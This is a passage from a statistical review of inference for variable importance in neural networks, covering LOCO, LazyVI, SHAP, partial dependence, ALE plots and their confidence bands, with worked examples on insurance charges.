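\psi_j=\mathbb E\big[(Y-f_{0,-j}(X_{-j}))^2\big]-\mathbb E\big[(Y-f_0(X))^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f_0(X)\mid X_{-j})\big].
$$

Each function is the best possible predictor from its covariates, so $\psi_j$ describes the population rather than a particular network. The last expression is the variance of the regression function among people who are alike on all the other covariates, averaged over the population. It is zero if the average response does not depend on covariate $j$ once the others are known, and positive otherwise. Dividing $\psi_j$ by the variance of the outcome gives the fall in $R^2$, the share of variance that the predictions explain, when covariate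 $j$ is left out. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes this measure as a nonparametric version of $R^2$, up to scaling.

### Two correlated covariates

*Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (Gao, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) uses a linear model to show how importance depends on the correlation between covariates. The model is $Y=X_1+X_2+\varepsilon$, where both covariates are normal with mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is $\rho$. Given $X_2$, $X_1$ has mean $\rho X_2$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. The best prediction of $Y$ without $X_1$ is therefore $(1+\rho)X_2$, and the importance of $X_1$ is $1-\rho^2$.

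The last column of the table gives the number of held-out records needed for the expected estimate to be 1.96 standard errors above zero. The calculation assumes a noise variance of one and perfectly trained models.

| Correlation | Rise in error without $X_1$ | Rise in error without either | Held-out records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 3.80 | 89 |
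| 0.99 | 0.02 | 3.98 | 780 |

Both coefficients are 1 in every row, and so is the average squared slope. At a correlation of 0.99, both covariates would be important by a slope measure, but each would be almost worthless by refitting. Both results are correct, because the outcome changes when $X_1$ changes and $X_2$ stays the same, but $X_1$ adds little to a prediction that already uses $X_2$. An analyst who dropped both covariates because each had a small importance would lose nearly all the predictive power, so it makes sense to test strongly correlated covariates as a group too.

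### The interval from held-out records

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, call their version of this method leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. The analyst splits the records into two parts and uses one part to train a model with covariate $j$ and another without it. For each record in the other part, the analyst then calculates the difference

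$$
d_i=|y_i-\hat f_{-j}(x_i)|-|y_i-\hat f(x_i)|.
$$

A positive $d_i$ means the prediction for record $i$ was worse without the covariate. The split is necessary because a model with more covariates can fit its training data better even when the extra covariate is noise. With $m$ held-out records, an approximate 95% interval for the mean difference is $\bar d\pm1.96\,s_d/\sqrt m$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) also considers the median difference, for which inference is valid under weaker assumptions. The median is also much less sensitive than the mean to a few very large errors.

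Once training is finished, the held-out differences are independent draws, so the interval needs few other assumptions. But the interval compares two fitted functions, and one may be more accurate for reasons unrelated to the covariate's effect.

Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) show the problem with an example in *xplainfi*, an article about their R package of the same name. They simulated 5,000 records with the outcome $2x_1+x_3$ plus noise. The covariate $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ but no effect of its own, and $x_4$ was unrelated to the other variables. After a Bonferroni correction, a LOCO test with random forests gave a p-value of about $2\times10^{-8}$ for $x_2$ and an even smaller one for $x_4$. Their estimated losses were only 0.002 and 0.004, compared with 0.75 for $x_1$ and 0.50 for $x_3$.

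The forests without $x_4$ evidently predicted slightly worse, perhaps because of a default setting. The forest software bases the number of covariates it tries at each split on the total number, so removing one also changes the tuning. A network could have the same problem if removing an input changed the best penalty or the point at which training stopped.

The same output shows why it matters which average a program reports. The estimate for $x_1$, 0.75, lies outside its interval of 1.05 to 1.29. The estimate appears to be a median, while the interval comes from a Wilcoxon test and is for the median of pairwise averages. The true mean loss, $4(1-0.8^2)=1.44$, is above both the estimate and the interval.

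Conclusions about the regression function require both models to be close to the best possible predictors. Singh and colleagues take the conditions for this from a general framework that Brian Williamson and colleagues published in 2023. The most important is that each fitted function's typical error must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. This rate is enough because squared error is flat around its minimum, so a small error in the function raises the loss only by the square of that error. With 10,000 records, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, which is also the scale of ordinary sampling error, $n^{-1/2}$. Training errors well below 0.1 would therefore hardly affect the estimated loss.

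### When the true loss is zero

This argument fails for an irrelevant covariate. If $\psi_j=0$, the best predictors with and without the covariate are the same function, so their errors are equal for every record. The difference then has no variance, and the normal approximation gives no threshold. The two fitted networks still differ a little, so software still computes a small positive standard error and a p-value, but that p-value depends largely on which network happened to train better.

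Suppose, for example, that the noise has a variance of one and that predictions are typically off by 0.06 for the full network and 0.08 for the smaller one, with unrelated errors. The expected difference in squared error is $0.0064-0.0036=0.0028$. With 10,000 held-out records its standard error is 0.0020, so a one-sided 5% test would reject the true null hypothesis about 40% of the time. Testing the same two networks on more records would make these false positives more frequent. If the smaller network were better by the same margin, the test on 10,000 records would reject only about 0.1% of the time.

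Gao and colleagues saw signs of this in a simulation with six covariates, three of them irrelevant. Their 95% intervals had good coverage for relevant covariates but poor coverage for irrelevant ones, even when they retrained the network in full. They suggest that a sample-splitting procedure from Williamson's framework might help.

One way to split the data is to measure the two networks' errors on separate held-out records. The noise then doesn't cancel, so the variance stays positive. In the example above, this would lower the false-positive rate from 40% to about 6%. But it also lowers the power. For the two covariates with a correlation of 0.99, the number of held-out records in the table would rise from 780 to about 79,000.

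### LazyVI

Testing 100 covariates by refitting means training 101 networks. Gao and colleagues' method, LazyVI, trains only the full network and then makes a correction for each missing covariate:

1. Train the network on the training records to obtain weights $\hat\theta$.
2. Replace covariate $j$ with its mean in every record. Call the altered record $x_i^{(j)}$.
3. Calculate the network's prediction for each altered record, $h_{\hat\theta}(x_i^{(j)})$, and the gradient $g_i$, which shows how that prediction responds to a small change in each weight.
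4. Find the change in the weights that best repairs the predictions:

$$
\Delta_j=\arg\min_{\omega}\ \frac1{n_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\Big(y_i-h_{\hat\theta}(x_i^{(j)})-\omega^Tg_i\Big)^2+\lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2 .
$$

5. Add $\Delta_j$ to the weights and compare the corrected network with the full one on held-out records.

Step 4 is a ridge regression of the prediction errors on the gradients, with $n_1$ training records. Gao and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. The regression has a single solution, which a computer can find much faster than it can train a network. The approximation is good if the weights need to change only a little. The method is named after "lazy training", in which the weights barely move from their starting values.

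In the example with two correlated covariates, the full model predicts $X_1+X_2$. Setting $X_1$ to zero leaves the prediction $X_2$ and the error $X_1+\varepsilon$. The gradient for the coefficient of $X_2$ is $X_2$, and regressing the error on it gives a correction of $\rho$ to that coefficient. The corrected prediction is $(1+\rho)X_2$, the best possible without $X_1$. Without step 4, the measured loss would be 1 at every correlation. Gao and colleagues call skipping this step dropout, and note that analysts often do it because it is fast.

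A comparison of the methods used 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 records with a yes-or-no outcome, and measured importance by the fall in classification accuracy without a covariate. LazyVI and full retraining both had little bias, and their confidence intervals reached the desired coverage. LazyVI took 0.6 seconds on average, including the choice of $\lambda$, and retraining took 7.5 seconds. In a simulation with 100 covariates, LazyVI came closer to the retraining estimate than dropout, linear regression or a random forest did.

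Gao and colleagues also predicted winter rainfall in the south-western United States from ten measures of ocean temperature, using data from a climate model. Several measures of the El Niño region were nearly collinear. Compared with retraining, dropout greatly overstated the importance of two of them, while LazyVI's estimates were much closer to those from retraining. The time saving was smaller in a larger version with 220 ocean locations, where LazyVI took 1.8 seconds and retraining took 3.2 seconds.

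The method must start from a well-trained, wide network. Estimates were much less accurate when the correction started from random weights, and coverage improved as the hidden layer grew wider. Gao and colleagues also tested a possible alternative for other architectures, in which they retrained from the full network's weights and stopped after one step. On an image network, this gave almost the same accuracy as full retraining and was five times as fast, but they have no theory to support it.

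### The extension to binary outcomes

Singh and colleagues adapted LazyVI to yes-or-no outcomes by replacing the ridge regression with a penalised logistic regression and measuring the loss by cross-entropy. They also tightened the theory, since Gao and colleagues had shown only that the approximation error is at most of the same order as sampling error, and Williamson's framework requires it to be smaller.

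Their simulation had 5,000 records and ten independent covariates, nine of which affected the outcome. One version used a linear signal, and the other used squares, waves, exponentials and a product. They compared LazyVI with logistic regression and with a 2022 method by Dai, Shen and Pan that also tests differences in prediction error.

| Method | Type I error, linear | Type I error, non-linear | Power, linear | Power, non-linear |
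|---|---|---|---|---|
| LazyVI | 0.059 | 0.047 | 1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Logistic regression | 0.041 | 0.037 | 1.00 | 0.03–1.00 |
| Dai, Shen and Pan | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.74–0.98 | 0.02–0.85 |

Logistic regression missed the three covariates whose effects were symmetric around zero. LazyVI detected all nine almost every time and ran four to five times faster than Dai, Shen and Pan's method.

The type I error rates are encouraging, but they come from a single irrelevant covariate that was independent of the others, and the theory doesn't explain them. Singh and colleagues' main theorem gives the estimate a normal distribution under the null hypothesis, but the variance it uses is that of the difference between two best predictors, which is zero when the null hypothesis is true. The theorem also requires the number of weights to grow more slowly than $\sqrt n/\log n$. This condition sets no limit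 for a particular sample size, but $\sqrt n/\log n$ is about 8 for 5,000 records, and the simulated network had about 3,000 weights.

Singh and colleagues tested which parts of an image distinguish a handwritten 8 from a 9. For the bottom half of the image, the estimated importance was 0.075 with retraining, 0.129 with LazyVI and 1.050 with dropout. For the small region where the lower loop of the 8 closes, LazyVI was 7% above retraining, while dropout was about four times too high. LazyVI was therefore much more accurate than dropout, but it can still overstate a large loss by more than 70%.

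The time savings in this application are less clear. The final LazyVI fit took about 4.5 seconds per region, compared with 11 to 25 seconds for retraining. However, these figures exclude 30 further fits Singh and colleagues used to choose the penalty. If each took even half as long as the final fit, LazyVI would have been slower overall.

Singh and colleagues also tested 15,837 genes, one at a time, for an association with cognitive impairment in 521 people. The ten most significant genes from LazyVI did not overlap with the ten from logistic regression. They cite earlier research linking some of the genes to Alzheimer's disease, but with so many tests and so few people, chance could easily have produced much of either list.

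### A limit on every test

Better networks or larger samples can't remove all of these assumptions. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) studied the null hypothesis that an outcome is independent of a covariate given the other covariates. They proved that, for continuous data, a test with a type I error of at most 5% under every distribution that satisfies this hypothesis has at most 5% power against every alternative. This holds for any sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

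Suppose that smoking affects charges at every BMI. We then change each person's BMI by less than a billionth, so that its distant decimal places encode whether the person smokes. In principle, BMI now reveals smoking status exactly, so smoking adds nothing once BMI is known, and the null hypothesis is true. But the altered records look the same as the originals, so a test that almost never rejects the null hypothesis for the altered data can't reject it much more often for the original data.

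Only the other covariates have to be continuous, so the theorem applies to smoking as well as to age. If the other covariates had only a few possible values, an analyst could test for dependence within each group of people who share the same values and combine the results. The theorem also covers tests of zero importance under squared error, because conditional independence implies zero importance, so a test that is valid whenever importance is zero must also be valid under conditional independence.

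Every useful test must therefore exclude some distributions. Wald tests assume that a network of known size generated the data, and Horel and Giesecke's slope test limits how sharply the regression function can bend. Refitting and LazyVI assume that the networks learn both regression functions quickly enough, which rules out patterns hidden in distant decimal places. The basic LOCO interval avoids the problem because it concerns only the two fitted functions.

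Another option is to assume that the distribution of the tested covariate given the others is known. An analyst can then draw many sets of artificial values of the covariate from this distribution, recalculate the test statistic for each set, and compare the results with the original. *The leave-one-covariate-out conditional randomization test* (2020) develops a test of this kind. Unlike the shuffling in Mandel and Barnett's permutation tests, drawing values this way preserves the correlations between covariates. But researchers seldom know the distribution and usually have to estimate it.

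Shah and Peters propose a test that needs two regressions instead. The analyst predicts the outcome from the other covariates, predicts the tested covariate from them too, and multiplies the two residuals for each record:

$$
R_i=\big(y_i-\hat m_Y(x_{i,-j})\big)\big(x_{ij}-\hat m_X(x_{i,-j})\big),\qquad T=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar R}{s_R}.
$$

Here $\bar R$ and $s_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the products. Under the null hypothesis, $T$ is approximately standard normal if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$, so one regression can converge slowly if the other converges fast enough. The residuals still vary when the covariate is irrelevant, so this test avoids the zero-variance problem of refitting.

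In exchange, the test detects only effects that leave the residuals correlated on average. If the outcome depends on $x^2$ and $x$ is symmetric around zero for all values of the other covariates, the test has no power, but a refitted network could detect the effect. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) states the same limitation and applies the test to groups of hidden nodes in a network that takes DNA sequences as input.

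### Permutation and Shapley importance

Many software packages measure a covariate's importance without refitting the model, or divide the model's predictive accuracy among the covariates. The table applies several such measures to $Y=X_1+X_2+\varepsilon$, assuming that the model has learned the regression function exactly.

| Importance of $X_1$ | Calculation | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.99 |
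|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting | Rise in error with the best model that lacks $X_1$ | 1 | 0.02 |
| Permutation | Rise in error after shuffling $X_1$ among records | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional | Rise in error after redrawing $X_1$ from its distribution given $X_2$ | 2 | 0.04 |
| Shapley share of accuracy | Average fall in error from adding $X_1$ before or after $X_2$, with refitting | 1 | 1.99 |
| Mean squared SHAP | Average squared contribution of $X_1$ to individual predictions | 1 | 1 |

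Permutation importance takes little computation because it needs only one trained model, but shuffling creates unrealistic combinations of covariates. Held-out records are enough to calculate an interval for the importance in one trained model, but for an interval that covers a type of model, the analyst has to train it repeatedly on random subsets of the data to see how much the importance varies.

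These subsets overlap, so their results are not independent, and the ordinary standard error, which assumes independence, is too small. In 2003, Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed replacing the factor $1/k$ in the variance, where $k$ is the number of subsets, with $1/k+n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$. With ten subsets that each use two-thirds of the records for training, this makes the interval about 2.4 times as wide.

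Burk and colleagues compared uncorrected and corrected intervals on their simulated data. The uncorrected intervals were even narrower than the range of results across the subsets, and Burk and colleagues call them invalid for inference. They describe the coverage of the corrected intervals as improved but still imperfect. Their comparison is a single example, so it shows the difference in width but not how often either kind of interval contains the true value.

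In the same example, the corrected interval for $x_2$ excluded zero (0.0005 to 0.0017 on the $R^2$ scale), although $x_2$ has no effect once $x_1$ is known. The interval may still be correct, because the models did use $x_2$ slightly as a substitute for $x_1$, and permutation importance measures such use. A conditional test, which replaced each covariate with an artificial copy that kept its correlations with the others, gave a p-value of 0.11 for $x_2$. The copies came from a normal distribution, which happened to be the correct one for these data.

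Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Here, a covariate's Shapley value is the gain in accuracy from adding it, averaged over every order in which the covariates could enter the model. At a correlation of 0.99, $X_1$ reduces the error by 3.96 if it enters first and by 0.02 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is 1.99. Correlated covariates thus share the credit, but a covariate with no effect of its own can also receive some if it is correlated with one that has an effect.

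Brian Williamson and Jean Feng developed confidence intervals for a version of this measure that refits the model, and the R package vimp provides them. Another version, SAGE, avoids refitting by averaging predictions over the missing covariates. Its intervals are based on the variation between randomly chosen orders of the covariates, but Burk and colleagues left them out of xplainfi because their coverage is unclear.

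The more familiar SHAP values divide each individual prediction among the covariates. Software commonly summarises them by their mean absolute or mean squared value. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, say that no method existed for putting confidence intervals around these summaries, and provide one. They consider the SHAP values of the regression function, not of a particular network. Inserting a fitted network into the formula would give a normally distributed estimate only if the network's error shrank faster than $n^{-1/2}$, which flexible models can't achieve. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore add correction terms that cancel the leading part of this error. The absolute value also has a kink at zero that prevents the usual calculation, so they replace it with a smooth curve that approaches it as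 the sample grows.

The method assumes that the outcome is bounded and that mixing covariate values from different people doesn't produce combinations that are impossible or extremely rare in the population. Strong correlations between covariates can violate the second assumption. The mean squared version is also likely to have trouble with an irrelevant covariate, because the covariate's SHAP values are zero for everyone. This removes the main source of normal variation in the estimate, as also happens with squared slopes and refitted networks.

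## Covariate-effect plots and their confidence bands

Covariate-effect plots show how a network's average prediction changes as one covariate changes, for example whether predicted charges rise or fall with age, and by how many dollars. A significance test can provide strong evidence that the predictions depend on age, but it doesn't show the direction or size of the effect. The average in these plots can hide effects that differ between people. A confidence band around the curve shows how uncertain the curve is, but many bands leave out part of the uncertainty. In one simulation, 95% bands had coverage of only 33% to 59% before a correction.

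### Partial dependence and the partial covariate effect

Jerome Friedman's partial dependence plot, proposed in 2001, is still among the most popular ways to interpret a model, according to *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026). To calculate the partial dependence at age 40, an analyst sets everyone's age to 40, leaves their other covariates as they are, and averages the predictions. For covariate $j$ at the value $x$, this is

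$$
\mathrm{PD}_j(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{NN}\big(x,\,x_{i,-j}\big),
$$

where $x_{i,-j}$ contains the other covariates of record $i$. Repeating the calculation for a range of ages gives a curve.

McInerney and Burke plot changes in this curve, because a change is closer to a regression coefficient. Their partial covariate effect (PCE) is the difference in partial dependence when the covariate rises by $d$:

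$$
\mathrm{PCE}_j(x,d)=\mathrm{PD}_j(x+d)-\mathrm{PD}_j(x).
$$

They suggest setting $d$ to one unit or one standard deviation. For a yes-or-no covariate such as smoking, $x$ is 0 and $d$ is 1, so the PCE compares the average prediction if everyone smoked with the average if nobody did.

In a linear model, the partial dependence is a straight line:

$$
\mathrm{PD}_j(x)=\beta_0+\beta_jx+\sum_{k\ne j}\beta_k\bar x_k .
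$$

In a linear model, the PCE of increasing covariate $j$ from $x$ to $x+d$ is $\beta_jd$, which equals the coefficient when $d=1$. For the insurance data, the linear model's PCE for ten more years of age is $2,570 at any starting age.

A linear effect therefore appears as a horizontal line in a PCE plot. McInerney and Burke describe the condition as a straight line, but a sloping straight line indicates a curved effect. For example, if the partial dependence is $x^2$, the PCE is $2dx+d^2$, a straight line with slope $2d$.

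An analyst could plot the average slope instead of a difference. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, argue for differences because the slope at one point can poorly approximate the effect of a whole step when the function is curved. A difference gives the exact change in the prediction over the step, but it doesn't show how the prediction varies within the step. It also requires a prediction at $x+d$, so a PCE plot should stop at least $d$ below the covariate's highest observed value.

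### From weight uncertainty to a confidence band

McInerney and Burke calculate the bands with the delta method, which converts uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about a quantity calculated from them. It uses the same covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ as the Wald tests. For each starting value $x$, the steps are:

1. Calculate the effect $b=\mathrm{PCE}_j(x,d)$ from the fitted weights.
2. Calculate the gradient $g$, which lists how much $b$ changes per unit of change in each weight and intercept.
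3. Calculate the variance of the effect, $g^T\hat\Sigma g$.
4. Take $b\pm1.96\sqrt{g^T\hat\Sigma g}$ as the 95% interval.

The method works because a small error $\delta$ in the weights changes the effect by about $g^T\delta$, which has variance $g^T\hat\Sigma g$.

For a network with one hidden layer and a continuous outcome, the derivative of a prediction with respect to the output weight $\gamma_k$ is the hidden node's value $h_{ik}$. The derivative with respect to the weight $\omega_{lk}$ from covariate $l$ to node $k$ is $\gamma_k\phi_h'(z_{ik})x_{il}$, where $z_{ik}$ is the node's weighted sum. The gradient of the PCE is the average of these derivatives when covariate $j$ is set to $x+d$, minus their average when it is set to $x$. The output intercept shifts both predictions equally, so the PCE's derivative with respect to it is zero.

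A network with one covariate and one logistic hidden node has the output $\gamma_0+\gamma\phi(\omega_0+\omega x)$. With the estimates below, the effect of increasing $x$ from 0 to 1 is $10\times(0.731-0.5)=2.31$.

| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error | Derivative of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weight $\gamma$ | 10 | 1 | 0.231 |
| Hidden intercept $\omega_0$ | 0 | 0.2 | −0.534 |
| Covariate weight $\omega$ | 1 | 0.2 | 1.966 |

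If the errors in the three parameters are uncorrelated, the effect has a standard error of 0.47. If the errors in $\gamma$ and $\omega$ have a correlation of −0.8, the standard error is only 0.27, because samples that overestimate one weight tend to underestimate the other, so the errors partly cancel. The 95% interval is then 1.78 to 2.84. An effect can therefore be much more certain than one would expect from the standard errors of the separate weights.

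The delta method also avoids a problem that affects squared slopes and refitted networks, whose usual variance formulas give zero for an irrelevant covariate. When all of a covariate's weights $\omega_{jk}$ are close to zero, the PCE is approximately

$$
d\sum_{k=1}^{q}\omega_{jk}\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma_k\phi_h'(z_{ik})\right),
$$

which usually has a positive variance even if the true weights are zero. But this is only one combination of the $q$ weights, whereas the joint Wald test examines all of them. A covariate can therefore be significant in the Wald test although its PCE band includes zero everywhere.

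The band also depends on the other assumptions of the Wald test, including that the network is the right size and has no redundant hidden nodes. In their simulations, McInerney and Burke measured coverage for the weights but not for the PCE bands. There is no good reason to trust the band in the setting where the standard errors of some weights were about four times too small, because it is calculated from the same matrix as those standard errors.

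### The insurance plots

McInerney and Burke plot the effects in the original units. The table compares their plots with the linear model's coefficients.

| Covariate | Linear model | Network's PCE plot |
|---|---|---|
| Age | $257 per year | Positive at all ages; increases until about 45, then decreases |
| BMI | $339 per unit | Positive between about 20 and 35; no clear effect outside this range |
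| Children | $476 per child | Positive, roughly constant and close to the linear effect |
| Smoking | $23,849 | $23,850 on average, but much larger at a high BMI |
| Region: south-west | −$960 | Small and negative |

The BMI plot differs most from the linear model's estimates. It shows an effect for people whose BMI is normal, overweight or in the lowest class of obesity, but not for those who are underweight or more severely obese. The linear model's single coefficient implies the same effect per unit of BMI over the whole range.

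The boundaries of 20 and 35 are approximate, partly because each point compares two BMI values one standard deviation apart. If charges jumped at a BMI of 30, the plot would show an effect at every starting value between $30 - d$ and 30. A smaller $d$ would locate the change more precisely.

The effect of age depends on smoking. For non-smokers, who make up most of the records, the curve resembles the overall one. For smokers, the effect is also positive, but it is largest among the young and decreases with age. Because the PCE measures a change in charges, not their level, a positive but decreasing effect means that predicted charges for smokers keep rising with age, but more slowly. The curve therefore does not support McInerney and Burke's interpretation that young smokers have higher expenses and older smokers have lower ones.

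The smoking effect matches the linear coefficient almost exactly. McInerney and Burke expected this, because a covariate with only two values can't have a nonlinear effect. The PCE and the linear coefficient can still differ if a yes-or-no covariate is related to another covariate and interacts with it. Suppose half of people have a low BMI and half a high one, and smoking adds $10,000 to charges in the first group and $40,000 in the second. The PCE is the average of these effects, $25,000. If 50% of the first group and 10% of the second smoke, a linear model with smoking and BMI group as covariates estimates about $17,900, because it gives more weight to the group with a more even mix of smokers and non-smokers.

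Unlike the linear table, the plots show the range over which BMI matters, how the effect of age changes, and how the effect of smoking depends on BMI. McInerney and Burke saw no sign that sex interacts with smoking or region. They judged these interactions by comparing curves and point estimates, and suggest testing them formally in future work.

### When averaging hides an effect

Suppose the regression function is $X_1X_2$, where the two covariates are independent and have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The partial dependence on $X_1$ is

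$$
\mathrm{PD}_1(x)=x\,\mathbb E[X_2]=0,
$$

so the plot is flat and the PCE is zero everywhere. The plot for $X_2$ is flat too. But both covariates matter. Raising $X_1$ by one unit raises the outcome by 2 for someone with $X_2=2$ and lowers it by 2 for someone with $X_2=-2$. The average squared slope in $X_1$ is 1, and a model without $X_1$ can do no better than predict zero for everyone. More data would only narrow the band around the flat line.

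One remedy is to plot the PCE with a second covariate held at chosen values. With $X_2$ fixed at 1, the PCE for $X_1$ is $d$, and with $X_2$ fixed at −1 it is $-d$. McInerney and Burke suggest two plots, one with the second covariate set to one standard deviation below its mean and one with it set to one standard deviation above. For a yes-or-no covariate, the two values are 0 and 1. Using these plots, they found that the effect of age differs between smokers and non-smokers.

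If covariate $j$ has no interactions, the function is a sum $g(x_j)+h(x_{-j})$. The second term cancels in the PCE, so the plots are the same at any values of the other covariates. Plots that differ by more than sampling error therefore indicate an interaction, but identical plots at two values don't rule one out. For example, if the function is $X_1(X_2^2-1)$ and $X_2$ is standard normal, the PCE of $X_1$ is zero when averaged over $X_2$, and also at $X_2=1$ and $X_2=-1$. But the slope in $X_1$ is −1 at $X_2=0$ and 3 at $X_2=2$.

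Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which Alex Goldstein and colleagues proposed in 2015, avoid the need to choose a second covariate. They show each record's prediction as covariate $j$ varies:

$$
\mathrm{ICE}_{ij}(x)=\mathrm{NN}\big(x,\,x_{i,-j}\big).
$$

The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. For the function $X_1X_2$, the curves are lines with different slopes, some rising and others falling. Without interactions, all the curves are parallel. If there are many records, an analyst can plot the curves for a random sample of them, but the sample may miss a small group with an unusual effect.

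ICE curves show that effects differ, but not which covariate is responsible. Scholbeck and colleagues propose calculating the change in prediction for each record and fitting a regression tree to these changes. The tree divides people into groups with similar effects, and the analyst reports an average for each group instead of a single overall average. For the insurance data, the tree would probably separate smokers from non-smokers. However, using the same records to find the groups and estimate their effects can exaggerate the differences between groups. The same problem arises when an analyst chooses a network and tests it on the same data.

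### Combinations that do not occur in the data

Setting everyone's covariate to the same value can create records unlike any real person. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model with both sex and pregnancy status, which would have to make predictions for pregnant men. (They published a later version with Siyu Zhou in 2021, under the title *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.)

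Correlated continuous covariates cause the same problem less visibly. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, 95% of people with $X_1=2$ have an $X_2$ between 0.95 and 2.65. The partial dependence at $X_1=2$ averages predictions over the $X_2$ values of the whole population, and about 83% of those values lie outside this range. Most of the predictions in the average are therefore for combinations of $X_1$ and $X_2$ on which the network had almost no training data.

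Hooker and Mentch examined the consequences using data simulated from a linear function of ten covariates. They trained networks with 20 hidden nodes on 50 datasets, with the first two covariates either independent or strongly correlated. The networks' partial dependence curves varied more between datasets when the covariates were correlated. Individual curves were reasonably close to the true relationship where there were data but could be far from it elsewhere.

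In a simpler example, the outcome depended only on $x_1$, and the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ was 0.9. The predictions of 100 networks differed much more from one another for combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ far from the data. Random forests' predictions in those regions were systematically wrong, which made $x_2$ look more important than it was.

Covariate-effect plots can be misleading when covariates are correlated and the model is flexible. A linear model does not have this problem if the true relationship is linear, because data from anywhere help to estimate the same line. A delta-method band reflects some of the flexible model's extra variation, since it depends on how precisely the data determine the weights. But the band also assumes that a network of the chosen size matches the regression function everywhere, including where there are no data to check this.

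An analyst can draw each ICE curve as a solid line only over values that are plausible for that person. This requires an estimate of how the covariate is distributed given the others. Averaging only the solid parts would introduce another error, because the average would include different people at different values of the covariate. As $x_1$ rose, the average would shift to people with a higher $x_2$, and the plot would attribute the effect of $x_2$ to $x_1$. Hooker and Mentch instead suggest fitting an additive model to the data or to the network's predictions, which gives one curve per covariate but leaves out interactions.

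### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) as a way to avoid extrapolation. An ALE plot averages small changes in prediction among people who already have similar values of the covariate, then adds these changes up:

$$
\mathrm{ALE}_j(x)=\int_{x_{\min}}^{x}\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial x_j}\,\middle|\,X_j=z\right]dz-\text{constant}.
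$$

Here $f$ is the function under study, and the constant centres the curve vertically. *Interpret-able feedback for AutoML systems* (2021) explains that, in practice, software replaces the slope with a difference over a short interval. For age, it might take everyone between 40 and 45, predict each person's charges at 40 and at 45, and average the differences. Adding up the averages for successive intervals gives the curve. Nobody's age changes by more than five years, so the artificial records stay close to real ones.

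ALE plots also need fewer predictions. With 1,338 records, a partial dependence plot with 50 points needs 66,900 predictions, while an ALE plot needs 2,676, regardless of the number of intervals.

The table compares the two with the marginal plot (M-plot), a simpler alternative that shows the average prediction among people with a given value of $X_1$. Both covariates are standard normal with correlation $\rho$, the functions are known exactly, and the entries omit constants.

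| Function | Partial dependence on $X_1$ | M-plot | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1+X_2$ | $x$ | $(1+\rho)x$ | $x$ |
| $X_2$ | 0 | $\rho x$ | 0 |
| $X_1X_2$ | 0 | $\rho x^2$ | $\rho x^2/2$ |

In the second row, $X_1$ has no effect, but the M-plot has a slope because $X_1$ is correlated with $X_2$. ALE avoids this error because it averages changes in prediction instead of predictions. In a linear model, the difference between two points on the ALE curve is also $\beta_jd$, so ALE could replace partial dependence in a PCE plot.

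The product in the last row is harder to interpret. Each person's prediction is a straight line in $X_1$, but the ALE curve is U-shaped when $\rho$ is positive, because people with a low $X_1$ tend to have a negative slope and people with a high $X_1$ a positive one. Nobody's prediction would follow this curve if their $X_1$ rose from −2 to 2. When the covariates are independent, the ALE curve is as flat as the partial dependence curve, so ALE doesn't solve the problem of averaging.

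If the function is a product of one part that depends on $X_1$ and another that depends on the other covariates, partial dependence recovers the shape of the first part, unless the second part averages to zero. ALE may not when the covariates are correlated. However, ALE is the safer choice when correlations are strong and the network would have to extrapolate to compute partial dependence. When correlations are weak, the two curves will usually be similar, and partial dependence is easier to explain.

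### Models altered to mislead

Extrapolation can also be used to produce a misleading plot deliberately. In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) altered a model of car insurance claims so that its partial dependence plots for driver's age and vehicle value became almost flat, and did the same for age and race in a model that predicted reoffending. The plots looked neutral, but the models still treated people differently, because nearly all of their predictions for real people stayed the same.

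Even in a simulation where each pair of covariates had a correlation of only 0.3, the altered model kept about 92% of the original predictions. The alteration flattened the plot of a covariate with a real effect and produced a rising curve for one with no effect.

These results matter because guidelines for US state insurance regulators expect insurers that use tree-based models to provide plots of how each covariate relates to the outcome. Xin and colleagues advise against using partial dependence plots to establish that a model is fair, especially when the company that supplies the plot benefits from a favourable result. Plotting all the ICE curves revealed anomalies in their altered model, but plotting only the 10th and 90th percentiles was much less effective. A confidence band around the partial dependence plot would not help, because it would surround the same misleading average.

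An analyst who trains a network honestly doesn't face this threat. But the study shows that two models can make nearly identical predictions for real people and have very different partial dependence plots, so accurate predictions don't guarantee an accurate plot.

### What the band covers

The delta method gives a separate interval at each value of the covariate. The resulting band is pointwise, meaning that each interval should contain the true effect at its own value in 95% of samples. The whole true curve lies inside the band less often. If ten such intervals were independent, all ten would contain the true effect in about 60% of samples. Intervals at neighbouring points on a smooth curve tend to miss the true effect together, so the actual figure is usually higher.

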